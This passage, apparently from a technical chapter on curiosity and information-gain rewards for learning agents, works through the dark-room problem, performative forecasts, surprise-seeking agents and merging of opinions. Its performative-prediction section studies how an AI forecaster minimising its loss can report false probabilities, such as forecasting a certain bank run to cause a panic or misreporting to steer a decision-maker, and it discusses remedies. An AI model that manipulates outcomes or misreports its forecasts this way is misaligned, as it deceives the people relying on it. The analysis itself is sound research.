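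An accuracy reward can produce exploration, but only as a search for something easier to predict. Once the agent has a perfectly predictable option, exploring further cannot increase its reward. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) similarly point out that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry with no prospect of predicting better afterwards.

### Expecting more than a dark room

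The problem takes its name from a dispute over the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things perceive and act so as to keep their surprise low. Free energy, in this sense, is an upper limit on surprise. Critics asked why, if so, animals play and explore. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the question in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

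Friston answers that surprise depends on the organism's model of the world as well as its sensations. He counts the body and everything evolution has built into it as part of this model. An animal adapted to a rich and changing environment expects one, so an empty dark room surprises it and it leaves, while animals adapted to caves stay in the dark.

Thornton doubts that this explains anything without an account of where the probabilities come from. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium that all minimise surprise but compute probabilities differently. Each detects a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first models light and solid shapes, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second models images as blobs and does nothing. The third models them as texture and wanders until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth uses knowledge of football, recognises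 a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. Clark objects that someone must still specify the environment and the period over which to average surprise.

The three-button device illustrates what the reply involves. Let the agent's reward be log₂ q(e), where q is a fixed expectation that gives a 1 a probability of 0.9. Each press of A now earns −3.32 bits and each press of B earns −1.74 on average, while the first press of C has an expected reward of −0.47. The agent therefore leaves A and presses C. It stays with C if C shows 1; otherwise it flips coin B forever, since B is then the only source of 1s.

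The agent has left its dark room because the penalty is now 0.15 bits for a 1 and 3.32 bits for a 0, whatever the agent believes. An ordinary reward of 3.17 for each 1 would produce exactly the same behaviour. The agent leaves only if the expectation q stays fixed. If q were the agent's own mixture, A would produce no surprise, because the mixture already predicts with certainty that A shows 0.

Sun and Firestone raise this difficulty for the theory of the brain. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can remove the mismatch by drinking or by changing her prediction, which may be easier. If she could not change the prediction, she would have to drink, but people do change it, for example when they fast or learn that the water is unsafe. Hunger alone need not create a mismatch. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in a dark room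 can predict his growing hunger perfectly well.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that goals are predictions the brain holds with high precision, or great confidence. Some predictions about bodily needs have this precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, objects that this brings desires back under another name, since a prediction counts as optimistic only if someone wants it to come true. They add that people make confident predictions they hope to defeat. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask his friends to stop him. If confident predictions caused the actions that fulfil them, his prediction should make him drink more.

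Some work within the theory explicitly treats prior preferences as an addition. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents that have these preferences from agents that don't, and says that the preferences solve the dark-room problem.

Evolution may have supplied the preferences in animals, but a designer of artificial agents has to supply them herself. In doing so she specifies a task, which an accuracy reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

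### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The agent's predictions have so far stayed private. If people read a forecast and react to it, researchers call the forecast performative. Publishing it is then also an action, and the agent may be able to choose a forecast for the reaction it would cause.

Suppose an agent forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a probability of 0.5, enough customers withdraw their money to make the probability 0.5, while announcing 0.99 causes a panic that makes it 0.99. Both forecasts are honest, because announcing them makes them true. The expected Brier loss is 0.25 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, so an agent that minimises this loss chooses 0.99 over 0.5, whatever the customers want. If a forecast of 0.01 would also make itself true, it would have the same expected loss as 0.99, so the agent's reward would give it no reason to prefer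 the outcome in which the bank survives.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study when such a forecaster is honest at all. In their own bank example, a newspaper's AI reports a probability r of a run on the bank, and the probability then becomes

p(r) = r − 1.5 (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

An honest report is one for which p(r) = r. There are three of these, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

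| Report | Probability of a run after the report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The best report is 1, which is false because a run is not certain. Reporting 1 also makes a run more likely than any honest report would. The log score helps only slightly. Its penalty for a mistaken report of 1 is infinite, which rules out 1, but the best report is still about 0.97.

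A dishonest report can have a lower expected loss than an honest one, even when there is only one honest report. Suppose the probability is p(r) = 0.7 + 0.25 (r − 0.7), so that readers' reactions shift it by a quarter of any change in the report r. The only honest report is 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.21. A report of 0.8 raises the true probability to 0.725 and lowers the expected loss to 0.205, because the gain from a more predictable outcome outweighs the small error in the report.

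Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule prevents this in general. For every such rule, there are cases where only one report is honest and some other report scores better. These cases are also typical. If the link between report and outcome is smooth and random in a suitable sense, with probability 1 no honest report strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. For the Brier score with two outcomes, their bound implies that the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most half the largest slope of p(r). With a slope of 0.25, the limit is 0.125, and the actual difference in the example above is 0.075. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear links, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These are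 toy models, but they show that the errors need not be negligible.

With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as she likes, but the stakes become very uneven. For a slope of at most 0.5 and an error of at most 0.01, Oesterheld and colleagues' rule makes accuracy about 360 times as important near a probability of two thirds as near one half. They prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

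A better training procedure holds the outcome probabilities fixed while the forecaster improves its report, then lets the world react, and repeats. Under suitable conditions the reports settle at an honest value, because the forecaster never chooses a report for its effect on the world. In the newspaper example, a first report below 0.6 leads to a final report of 0.1, and one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. The final forecast is honest either way, but the arbitrary starting point determines whether the bank will probably survive.

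### Forecasts nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed removing the influence by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. A random device might seal one forecast in a hundred. People read the other ninety-nine, which earn nothing, and a program opens and scores the sealed one once the outcome is known. If the forecaster can't tell in advance which forecasts the device will seal, it does best to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer. A sealed forecast cannot affect the outcome, so under a strictly proper rule the forecaster again maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the general idea as making the system predict counterfactual worlds that it cannot influence.

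The scheme has drawbacks. Ten thousand forecasts yield only about a hundred scores to learn from, and nobody can act on the sealed forecasts, even if one warns of an epidemic. Sealing more forecasts gives more feedback but leaves fewer to use. The seal must also be secure, since a forecaster that could influence which forecasts people read would regain its influence over the score.

The scheme's most basic limitation is that the published forecasts describe a world in which nobody has read them. Suppose a run on the newspaper's bank has a probability of 0.2 if no forecast appears. The forecaster reports 0.2, but once the newspaper prints it, the probability falls to 0.158 by the formula above. The scheme therefore suits questions where readers' reactions have little effect on the outcome, or where readers want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

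### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Sometimes any forecast would make itself wrong once published, so no honest report exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents those cases. They propose a conditional forecast, which states how many cases to expect with distancing and how many without. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision, both numbers can be true whatever the government decides.

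The forecaster can still gain by influencing the decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. The decision-maker takes whichever action looks better according to the forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If she reports 0.2 for the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and her expected loss falls to about 0.19. Her false forecast is never tested, because the decision-maker doesn't take the better action.

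Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters compete and to score each by how much better it predicts than the others. Suppose the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each action. If two forecasters both report 0.2 for the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse action and both score 0. If one switches to the honest 0.5, the decision-maker takes the better action and the honest forecaster beats the other by 0.09. Forecasters no longer gain by steering towards a predictable outcome, since that helps both equally. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action, and he reports that training on this score in a toy environment improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, a strong assumption for systems that are still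 learning.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models questions with two outcomes, adds audits, and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee honest conditional forecasts when a forecast can influence the decision in arbitrary ways. They propose scoring only the forecaster's own error, (p − r)², and leaving out the noise. In the first bank example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99 would both have an expected loss of zero, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the panic.

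The designer does not know p, but she can estimate the error if she observes n outcomes under the same forecast. If a share s of them are 1s, the estimate is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for the chance variation in s, so the estimate is right on average when n is at least two. The method could work for daily traffic forecasts, but not for a single election.

With this score, the agent in the three-button device would no longer prefer the predictable button A to coin B, because it already knows B's true probabilities. It would still avoid C, the only button it could learn from. A first press of C would have an expected loss of 0.09, since the agent's report of 0.9 is wrong by 0.1 if the bit is 1 and by 0.9 if it is 0.

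## Rewarding surprise and rewarding information gain

All the accuracy rewards above keep the agent away from button C. A simple remedy is to reverse the sign of the logarithmic score. The agent then receives −log₂ ξ(e) for a percept e, so its reward is largest for the percepts it least expected. The knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau proposed in 2011 uses this idea and tries to reach histories that are improbable under its mixture. This is a sensible way to learn as long as every hypothesis is deterministic.

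### Improbable histories and refuted hypotheses

Every percept either agrees with a deterministic hypothesis or refutes it. The mixture's probability for a whole history is therefore the total prior weight of the hypotheses that survive it:

ξ(history) = Σ w(ν), summed over every ν that predicts exactly these percepts

A history with a probability of 1/8 rules out seven eighths of the prior weight, so seeking improbable histories is the same as seeking to rule out as much weight as possible.

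Suppose a box hides a number from 1 to 8, and the agent considers all eight equally likely. If it asks whether the number is above 4, either answer has a surprise of 1 bit. If it asks whether the number is 1, a yes has a surprise of 3 bits and comes one time in eight, while a no has a surprise of 0.193 bits. The average is 0.544 bits. An agent that maximises average surprise therefore asks questions that halve the remaining possibilities, and it finds the number after three of them.

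When all hypotheses are deterministic, surprise also measures exactly how far the agent's beliefs move. A percept e with probability ξ(e) multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that predicted it by 1/ξ(e). The divergence of the new weights from the old ones is then log₂(1/ξ(e)), which is the surprise of the percept. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents have the same value function in this case.

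Aslanides and colleagues describe a Shannon version of Orseau's agent, whose reward is −log₂ ξ, and a Square version, whose reward is −ξ. The Square version's expected reward for one percept is −Σ ξ(e)². With deterministic hypotheses, Σ ξ(e)² is the expected weight of the hypotheses that survive, so this agent maximises the expected weight of the hypotheses it refutes.

The two versions can rank tests differently. Suppose there are 100 equally likely deterministic hypotheses and two tests. For test X, 50 hypotheses predict one result and the other 50 predict another. For test Y, 75 hypotheses predict the same result and each of the other 25 predicts a unique result.

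| Test | Average surviving weight | Expected surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | 0.565 | 1.97 |

The Square agent chooses X. The Shannon agent chooses Y, which has a one-in-four chance of identifying the true hypothesis immediately. The Shannon agent's logarithmic reward is useful because successive surprises add up, but the reward for a single percept has no upper limit.

Leike and Hutter define the entropy-seeking agent using the logarithmic version. The value of a policy π up to step m is

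V(π) = −Σ ξ(x) · log₂ ξ(x), summed over every series x of percepts that could arrive up to step m

Here ξ(x) is the mixture's probability for x, given the history so far and the actions that π would take. The value is the entropy of the agent's future percepts, which equals the sum of the expected surprises at each step. The agent plans backwards from step m, as AIXI does, but uses surprise in place of the teacher's reward.

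### Known noise as a permanent source of reward

The agent knows that button B is a fair coin, so every press of B has an expected surprise of 1 bit. The first press of C has an expected surprise of 0.469 bits, and later presses have none.

| Plan for ten presses | Total expected surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| A every time | 0 |
| C every time | 0.469 |
| C once, then B nine times | 9.469 |
| B every time | 10 |

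The entropy-seeking agent presses B forever. Trying C even once would reduce its reward by 0.531 bits, however long its horizon. Like the prediction-seeking agent, which preferred A, it never learns what C shows.

Weaker noise does less harm. If B showed a 1 only 5 per cent of the time, its entropy would be 0.286 bits, less than the expected reward for the first press of C. The agent would then press C once and return to B for good. It carries out only the experiments that are more surprising than the noise. If some action makes every possible percept equally likely, the entropy is as high as possible, so no experiment can ever have a higher expected reward.

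Leike and Hutter describe the agent as distracted by noise when it should be trying to distinguish environments. The mistake is to treat an improbable history as an informative one. Any particular series of ten results from B has a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits of surprise. But both hypotheses about C assign it that probability, so their weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

### Surprise from missing probability

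An entropy-seeking agent can also go wrong in an environment with no random percepts, because of the missing probability in semimeasures such as Solomonoff's mixture. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions, α and β, and two equally likely environments. The agent considers only the next percept.

After α, one environment returns 0 with probability 0.1 and the other returns 1 with probability 0.1. After β, both return 0 with probability 0.5. In all other cases the environment ends and returns nothing. The agent can learn which environment it is in only through α.

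| Action | Mixture's probability of 0 | Mixture's probability of 1 | Value without normalisation | Value with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.432 | 1 |
| β | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without normalisation, the agent prefers β, although it can learn nothing from β. Only the percept 0 can follow β, but the formula still gives it a surprise of 1 bit because half of the probability is missing. With Solomonoff's normalisation, the 0 after β has a probability of 1 and no surprise, while the two possible percepts after α each have a probability of one half, so the agent chooses α.

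The repair works only if the calculation leaves out the ending. Suppose the designer instead represents an ending by a third symbol. The probabilities after α become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, with an entropy of 0.569 bits. After β they are 0.5 for a 0 and 0.5 for an ending, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the agent prefers β again. The ending is then a random percept, like the result of coin B, and normalisation does not correct for random percepts.

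### Subtracting the noise

The successor that Orseau et al. introduced in 2013 does not count noise as information. Its reward follows from a subtraction. Take the surprise the agent expects from the next percept, and subtract the surprise it would still expect on average if someone told it the true environment:

expected gain = −Σ ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e) + Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) · log₂ ν(e)

Since ξ(e) is the sum of w(ν) · ν(e), the two terms combine into

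expected gain = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) · log₂( ν(e) / ξ(e) ) = Σ w(ν) · D(ν‖ξ)

The expected gain is therefore the average divergence of the mixture from the individual hypotheses. If all hypotheses make the same prediction, the mixture makes it too and the gain is zero, however noisy the percept is. Bayes' rule gives another reading of the same quantity. The ratio ν(e)/ξ(e) is the factor by which the percept changes the weight of ν, so

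expected gain = Σ ξ(e) · D(weights after e ‖ weights before e)

This is the information-gain reward, the average distance that the agent's beliefs will move.

| Button | Expected surprise (bits) | Surprise left if the environment were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, first press | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| C, later presses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with this reward presses C, and afterwards it has no reason to prefer any button. In the example with α and β, it prefers α even if an ending counts as a symbol. α has a one in ten chance of returning a 0 or a 1, which would settle the question, so its expected gain is 0.1 bits, and β's is zero.

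The reward is also closely related to Boeken and colleagues' proposal to score a forecaster only on its own error. The information-seeking agent looks for situations where it expects this error, measured as a divergence, to be large, because it has something to learn there.

For a plan of several steps, the percept e becomes a whole series of percepts up to the horizon. Leike's definition of the value is

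V(π) = Σ w(ν) · D(ν‖ξ), where ν and ξ give probabilities to whole series of percepts under π

This formula does not specify when the agent should learn. If the agent always looks ten steps ahead and weights them equally, pressing C now and pressing it at the next step are both worth 0.469 bits. The same tie recurs at the next step, so the agent could postpone C forever while always following an optimal plan. If each step instead has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, waiting one step lowers the value to 0.422 bits, so the agent presses C immediately.

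Leike and Aslanides et al. both write the reward for a single percept as the drop in the entropy of the agent's weights. Unlike the divergence, this drop can be negative, but the two have the same average, as the first press of C shows.

| Result | Probability | Divergence (bits) | Drop in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.469 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.469 |
| Average | | 0.469 | 0.469 |

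An agent that plans with exact averages behaves the same way under both definitions, but a designer who records the rewards it actually receives will see a difference. The divergence gives a large reward for the unexpected result and a small one for the expected result, while the drop in entropy is the same for both.

### Noise relative to the hypotheses

In the three-button example, the agent knows from the start that B is a fair coin. Suppose it instead assigns a probability of one half to the coin and one half to a mechanism that strictly alternates, starting with 0. The probability that the first press gives 0 is then 0.75 under the mixture, and the expected surprise is 0.811 bits. If the agent knew which mechanism B uses, the expected surprise would average 0.5 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.311 bits.

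If the first press shows 1, the alternating mechanism is refuted and further presses of B have no expected gain. If it shows 0, the alternating mechanism now has a weight of 2/3, and a second press has an expected gain of 0.317 bits. The agent keeps investigating B while a pattern remains plausible and loses interest as it becomes sure that B is a coin.

An information-gain reward solves the problem of known noise, but the agent still cannot recognise a pattern that none of its hypotheses allows for. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) gives a simple example. If an unknown number affects an agent's predictions only through its sign, the agent can never learn more about the number than its sign.

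An information-gain reward is also harder to compute than a surprise reward. Surprise depends only on the mixture's probability for the percept that arrived, while information gain depends on how the percept changed the weights of the hypotheses. That change is simple to compute for two hypotheses but difficult for a predictor that does not represent its uncertainty explicitly.

Information gain is older than these agents. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed rating an experiment by how much information it is expected to provide about an unknown quantity. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied information gain to learning agents in 1995. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) credits both their work and that of Orseau et al., and expresses the reward within active inference, the account of action in Friston's free-energy principle.

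Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who studied what attracts human attention, called the divergence between beliefs after and before an observation "Bayesian surprise". "Surprise" therefore has two meanings in this literature. A flip of coin B has 1 bit of surprise in the ordinary sense but zero Bayesian surprise.

### A test that is sometimes wrong

Most real observations combine information with noise. Suppose a rock contains one of two minerals, which the agent considers equally likely, and a detector identifies the right one 80 per cent of the time. Its errors on separate uses are independent.

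Before the first use, both readings are equally likely, so the expected surprise is 1 bit. If the agent knew the mineral, it would still have 0.722 bits of uncertainty about whether the detector would err. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.278 bits.

After one reading, the agent gives the indicated mineral a probability of 0.8. The probability that a second reading agrees with the first is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the expected surprise is 0.904 bits. Subtracting the same 0.722 bits leaves 0.182 bits.

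| Use of the detector | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected gain (bits) | Total expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Second | 0.904 | 0.182 | 0.461 |
| Third, as estimated at the start | 0.855 | 0.133 | 0.594 |

An entropy-seeking agent would value the third use almost as highly as the first, because most of the surprise comes from the detector's errors. The information-seeking agent values it less than half as much.

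The gain from the next use can also rise. If the first two readings disagree, the agent is back at equal probabilities, and a third reading is again worth 0.278 bits. By then the agent has received 0.6 bits of reward, even though its beliefs are the same as when it started. The first reading moved its beliefs by a divergence of 0.278 bits, and the second moved them back by 0.322 bits.

Sun and colleagues demonstrate this effect by simulating an agent that starts out fairly confident that three outcomes are equally likely. The agent learns from 1,000 samples drawn with actual probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The sum of the gains from each sample rises steadily, but the divergence of the agent's current beliefs from its original ones goes up and down, because some samples move the beliefs back towards the prior. The two measures can differ greatly, so a designer should not treat an agent's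 total reward as the amount it now knows.

### How much there is to learn

The two measures do have the same expected value under the agent's own mixture before the percepts arrive, so the expected gain at each step equals the expected drop in the entropy of the weights. Over many steps, these drops add up to the initial entropy minus the expected final entropy. Entropy cannot be negative, so the total expected gain is at most the entropy of the prior.

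This limit is 0.469 bits for the three-button device, 1 bit for the two minerals (however often the agent uses the detector), and 6.64 bits for 100 equally likely hypotheses. An entropy-seeking agent has no such limit, because it gets another bit from every flip of a coin it already knows to be fair.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the entropy of the prior can be infinite. Becoming certain of a hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−k) is worth k bits. Suppose that the hypotheses with weights of about 2^(−k) together hold a share of 1/(k(k+1)) of the agent's belief. These shares sum to one, as they should. But the expected total gain is then about

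1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. The universal prior has infinite entropy for this reason. Up to a constant factor, it gives every hypothesis at least as much weight as any computable prior does, including priors of this kind. Each single environment still offers a finite gain of K(μ) bits, but the average over all of them is infinite.

A continuous unknown has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. The agent can always estimate this probability more precisely, so the total expected gain grows with the logarithm of the number of flips. It is about 2.7 bits for 100 flips and 6.0 bits for 10,000. The expected gain per flip keeps shrinking, so the problem of known noise does not return. After 100 flips, the next one has an expected gain of about 0.007 bits, while an entropy-seeking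 agent would still value it at up to a full bit.

An infinite total is a problem for an agent that counts every future step equally and has no final step. Suppose one plan flips the coin forever, while another waits a million steps and then flips it forever. Both have infinite value, so the agent has no reason to prefer the plan that starts learning at once. According to Leike, an agent with an infinite horizon needs either discounting or a prior with finite entropy.

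Discounting keeps the total expected gain finite whenever the number of possible percepts is fixed. A binary percept can give at most 1 bit of expected gain, so if each step weighs 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is at most 10 bits. Sun and colleagues interpret the discount as a constant chance at each step that the agent has to leave the environment. They also give an example where discounting fails. The agent can choose from a growing list of slot machines, and the newer machines have more and more possible outcomes. If the list grows fast enough, the available gain increases faster than the discount shrinks it, and the total is infinite again.

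Even with a finite total, the agent may learn nothing useful, because the reward counts bits regardless of what they are about. If a book contains a million random decimal digits, each digit the agent reads gives it 3.32 bits. An experiment that decides between two equally likely theories of gravity gives it 1 bit. With both available, the agent reads a digit first, and if time is short it may never run the experiment. Unlike the noise from coin B, the digits are fixed, so the agent does learn them. A designer who considers some knowledge more valuable has to express that in the hypotheses or in an additional reward.

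### The expected posterior equals the prior

Before using the detector, the agent knows that its beliefs will change, but it cannot expect them to change in a particular direction. For any hypothesis ν, the average of its weight after the next percept is

Σ ξ(e) · w(ν after e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e) = w(ν)

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of the possible percepts under ν sum to one. With an unnormalised semimeasure, the sum can be less than one, and then the equality fails. For button C, the hypothesis that the bit is 1 will have weight 1 with probability 0.9 and weight 0 with probability 0.1, so its expected weight is 0.9, the same as its current weight.

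The agent can therefore plan how much to learn but not what to conclude. Suppose a designer rewarded increases in the agent's confidence that the rock contains the first mineral and penalized decreases at the same rate. Every test would then have an expected reward of zero, so the agent would have no reason to use the detector. The information-gain reward is positive on average because a change of belief in either direction counts as a gain.

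An experimenter also cannot raise her average final belief by choosing when to stop. Suppose she starts at equal probabilities and keeps using the detector until she gives the first mineral a probability of at least 0.99. If she expected to succeed more than 0.5/0.99 of the time, or about 50.5 per cent, her average final belief would be higher than 0.5, which the equality rules out. In the remaining cases she could go on testing forever without reaching her target.

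All these averages use the agent's own mixture. An observer who already knows that the rock contains the first mineral would calculate a different average. For this observer, the detector has a probability of 0.8 of raising the agent's weight for that mineral to 0.8, and a probability of 0.2 of lowering it to 0.2, which gives an average of 0.68. The observer therefore expects the agent to move towards the truth, although the agent cannot know which direction that is.

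### Planning what to learn

An agent that always chose the test with the highest immediate gain would often learn too little. Suppose the agent has two steps left to identify the mineral. It can use the detector twice, or it can spend one step fetching an instrument that is always right and then use that.

| Plan | Gain at the first step (bits) | Expected gain at the second step (bits) | Total (bits) |
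|---|---|---|---|
| Use the detector twice | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.461 |
| Fetch the instrument, then use it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A short-sighted agent uses the detector, because fetching the instrument teaches it nothing in itself. Sun and colleagues show how to find the better plan. They define the curiosity value of an action recursively, from the number of steps n that remain:

value(action, n) = expected gain from the action + average over percepts of the best value with n − 1 steps left

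With one step left, the value is the expected information gain. The agent works backwards from there, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues prove that the resulting policy maximises the total expected information gain over the agent's lifetime.

The proof needs gains at different steps to add up. If h is the history now, h′ a later one and h″ a later one still, then once the agent has reached h′,

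E[gain from h to h″] = gain from h to h′ + E[gain from h′ to h″]

The equation holds because the expected posterior equals the prior. It does not hold for the gains that the agent actually receives, as the two contradictory detector readings showed, and Sun and colleagues warn that it need not hold for other measures of learning. Since the gain from past steps is fixed, the equation also means that an agent that maximises what it can still learn maximises its total learning since the beginning.

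Planning also affects the order of experiments. Suppose the three-button device has a fuse that, when pulled, destroys the device but reveals another unknown bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected gain is 1 bit from pulling the fuse and 0.469 bits from pressing C, so a short-sighted agent pulls the fuse first and never learns about C. An agent that plans two steps ahead presses C and then pulls the fuse, for an expected total of 1.469 bits.

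Orseau et al. report that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and this example shows one reason why. Destroying the device would leave the agent nothing to learn, and so no later reward. This protection depends on how much the agent could still learn within its horizon, so with a single step left, the agent in the example pulls the fuse.

The full calculation soon requires too much computation. With three buttons and two possible percepts, planning only ten steps ahead involves about 60 million branches.

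Sun and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation, for environments with a limited number of states in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. For each state and action, the agent counts how often each next state has followed. It then plans as if these counts, and therefore the expected gains, stayed the same throughout the plan. After each real step, it updates the counts and plans again. The computation needed to solve each planning problem grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

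The simplification makes repeated tests look too attractive. With fixed counts, using the same detector ten times appears to give ten times the gain of using it once. The error matters most at the beginning, when a single observation can change the agent's beliefs a lot. Sun and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/c², where c is the smallest total count for any state and action. The expected gain shrinks only about as fast as 1/c, so the error becomes small even relative to the gain. This last result assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out traps.

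## Checking that the agent learns the true environment

The information-seeking agent presses C once and then knows everything about its device. In a larger environment, a designer can't confirm this by inspection. The reward that the agent has collected does not settle the matter either, because contradictory observations can earn reward and still leave the agent's beliefs where they started. The designer needs a proof that the beliefs end up right, and "right" can mean three things:

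- **On-policy prediction:** the agent correctly predicts what follows from the actions it takes.
- **Off-policy prediction:** the agent also correctly predicts what would follow from actions it does not take.
- **Identification:** the weight of the true hypothesis μ tends to 1.

Identifying the true environment μ is the strongest kind of learning. If μ has a weight of 0.99, the mixture's probability for any event is within 0.01 of the true probability, whatever the agent does next. An agent can predict well without having identified μ, and it can predict the results of the actions it takes without knowing anything about the results of those it doesn't take.

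The agent that presses only button A, for example, is always right about A, but its weights for C's bit stay at 0.9 and 0.1. If the bit is 0, the agent still assigns probability 0.9 to getting a 1 from C after a million steps. Its percepts would not reveal the mistake, so the designer would have to press C herself to find it.

### Merging of opinions

On-policy prediction rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. Let P be the true probability distribution over endless sequences of percepts, and Q the learner's. The theorem has one condition, which is that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. The learner, in other words, must not rule out anything that could really happen. Then, with probability 1 under P,

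largest value of | Q(A | percepts so far) − P(A | percepts so far) | over all events A → 0

The events may concern the entire infinite future.

The example of the fair and loaded coins shows how quickly opinions can merge. One observer starts by giving the fair coin a weight of 0.5, and another gives it 0.99. The coin they watch is loaded. After 100 flips with 75 ones, they give the loaded coin weights of 0.999998 and 0.9998 respectively. Their probabilities for any future event now differ by at most about 0.0002.

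A Bayesian mixture meets the condition whenever it gives μ a weight above zero. By dominance, the mixture assigns every event at least w(μ) times its true probability, so it cannot assign zero to an event whose true probability is positive. Leike calls the theorem's conclusion strong merging and distinguishes it from two weaker forms.

| Form of merging | What the learner comes to predict correctly | Example |
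|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every event in the infinite future | A mixture that includes the true distribution |
| Weak | Any fixed number of coming percepts | A uniform prior over the share of black ravens |
| Almost weak | The same, except at a vanishing share of steps | In an endless series of 1s, a predictor that is certain of each 1 except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives a 1 a probability of one half |

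An agent with the uniform prior learns to predict the color of the next raven, but it always gives probability zero to the law that all ravens are black. If the law holds, the agent's beliefs therefore never merge strongly with the truth. This makes the prior unsuitable for an agent meant to discover laws, though a designer who cares only about predicting the next few percepts can accept it.

A good record of guesses establishes even less than weak merging does. In another of Leike's examples, a coin shows 1 with probability 1/3, but the learner always believes the probability is 1/4. The learner guesses 0 at every flip, as would someone who knew the true probability, so both make the same errors.

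### Why untaken actions escape the theorem

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns an observer who only watches, but it also applies to an agent that affects what it sees, because a policy and an environment together give a probability to every history. The agent's mixture therefore merges with the true distribution over the histories that its own policy can produce. Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent with Solomonoff's prior learns the value of its own policy but generally not the results of actions it does not take.

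The theorem holds when the agent presses only A. Under this policy, the event "C shows a 0 at some point" has probability zero in both the true environment and the mixture, because the agent never presses C. The two distributions agree about every event that can happen under this policy, and differ only about what C would show if the agent pressed it.

The gap can leave an agent that works for a teacher's reward with less reward than it could get. Suppose each press of A gives a reward of 0.5, C gives 1 whenever it shows a 0, and each step weighs half as much as the one before. Pressing A forever is worth 1. Trying C first is worth 2 if the bit is 0, because the agent can keep pressing C. If the bit is 1, the agent returns to A, and trying C first is worth 0.5. If the agent gives these two cases weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.65, so it stays with A. It correctly estimates the value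 of its own policy as 1. But if the bit is 0, it could have had 2, and it will never learn this from what it observes.

### Theorems for agents that seek knowledge

An agent rewarded for learning has a reason to press C, and several theorems make this precise. Orseau proved in 2011 that the original knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the gap between the value of its policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero over time. Leike and Hutter state that the two later agents, the entropy-seeking agent and the information-seeking agent, are also strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, each by its own measure of value.

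Orseau et al. define the information-seeking agent for environments that contain chance, with any countable class of hypotheses and any prior. They focus on the class of all stochastic computable environments with a universal prior, and prove that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

| Agent | True environment | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|
| Any Bayesian agent | Any in the class | On-policy prediction |
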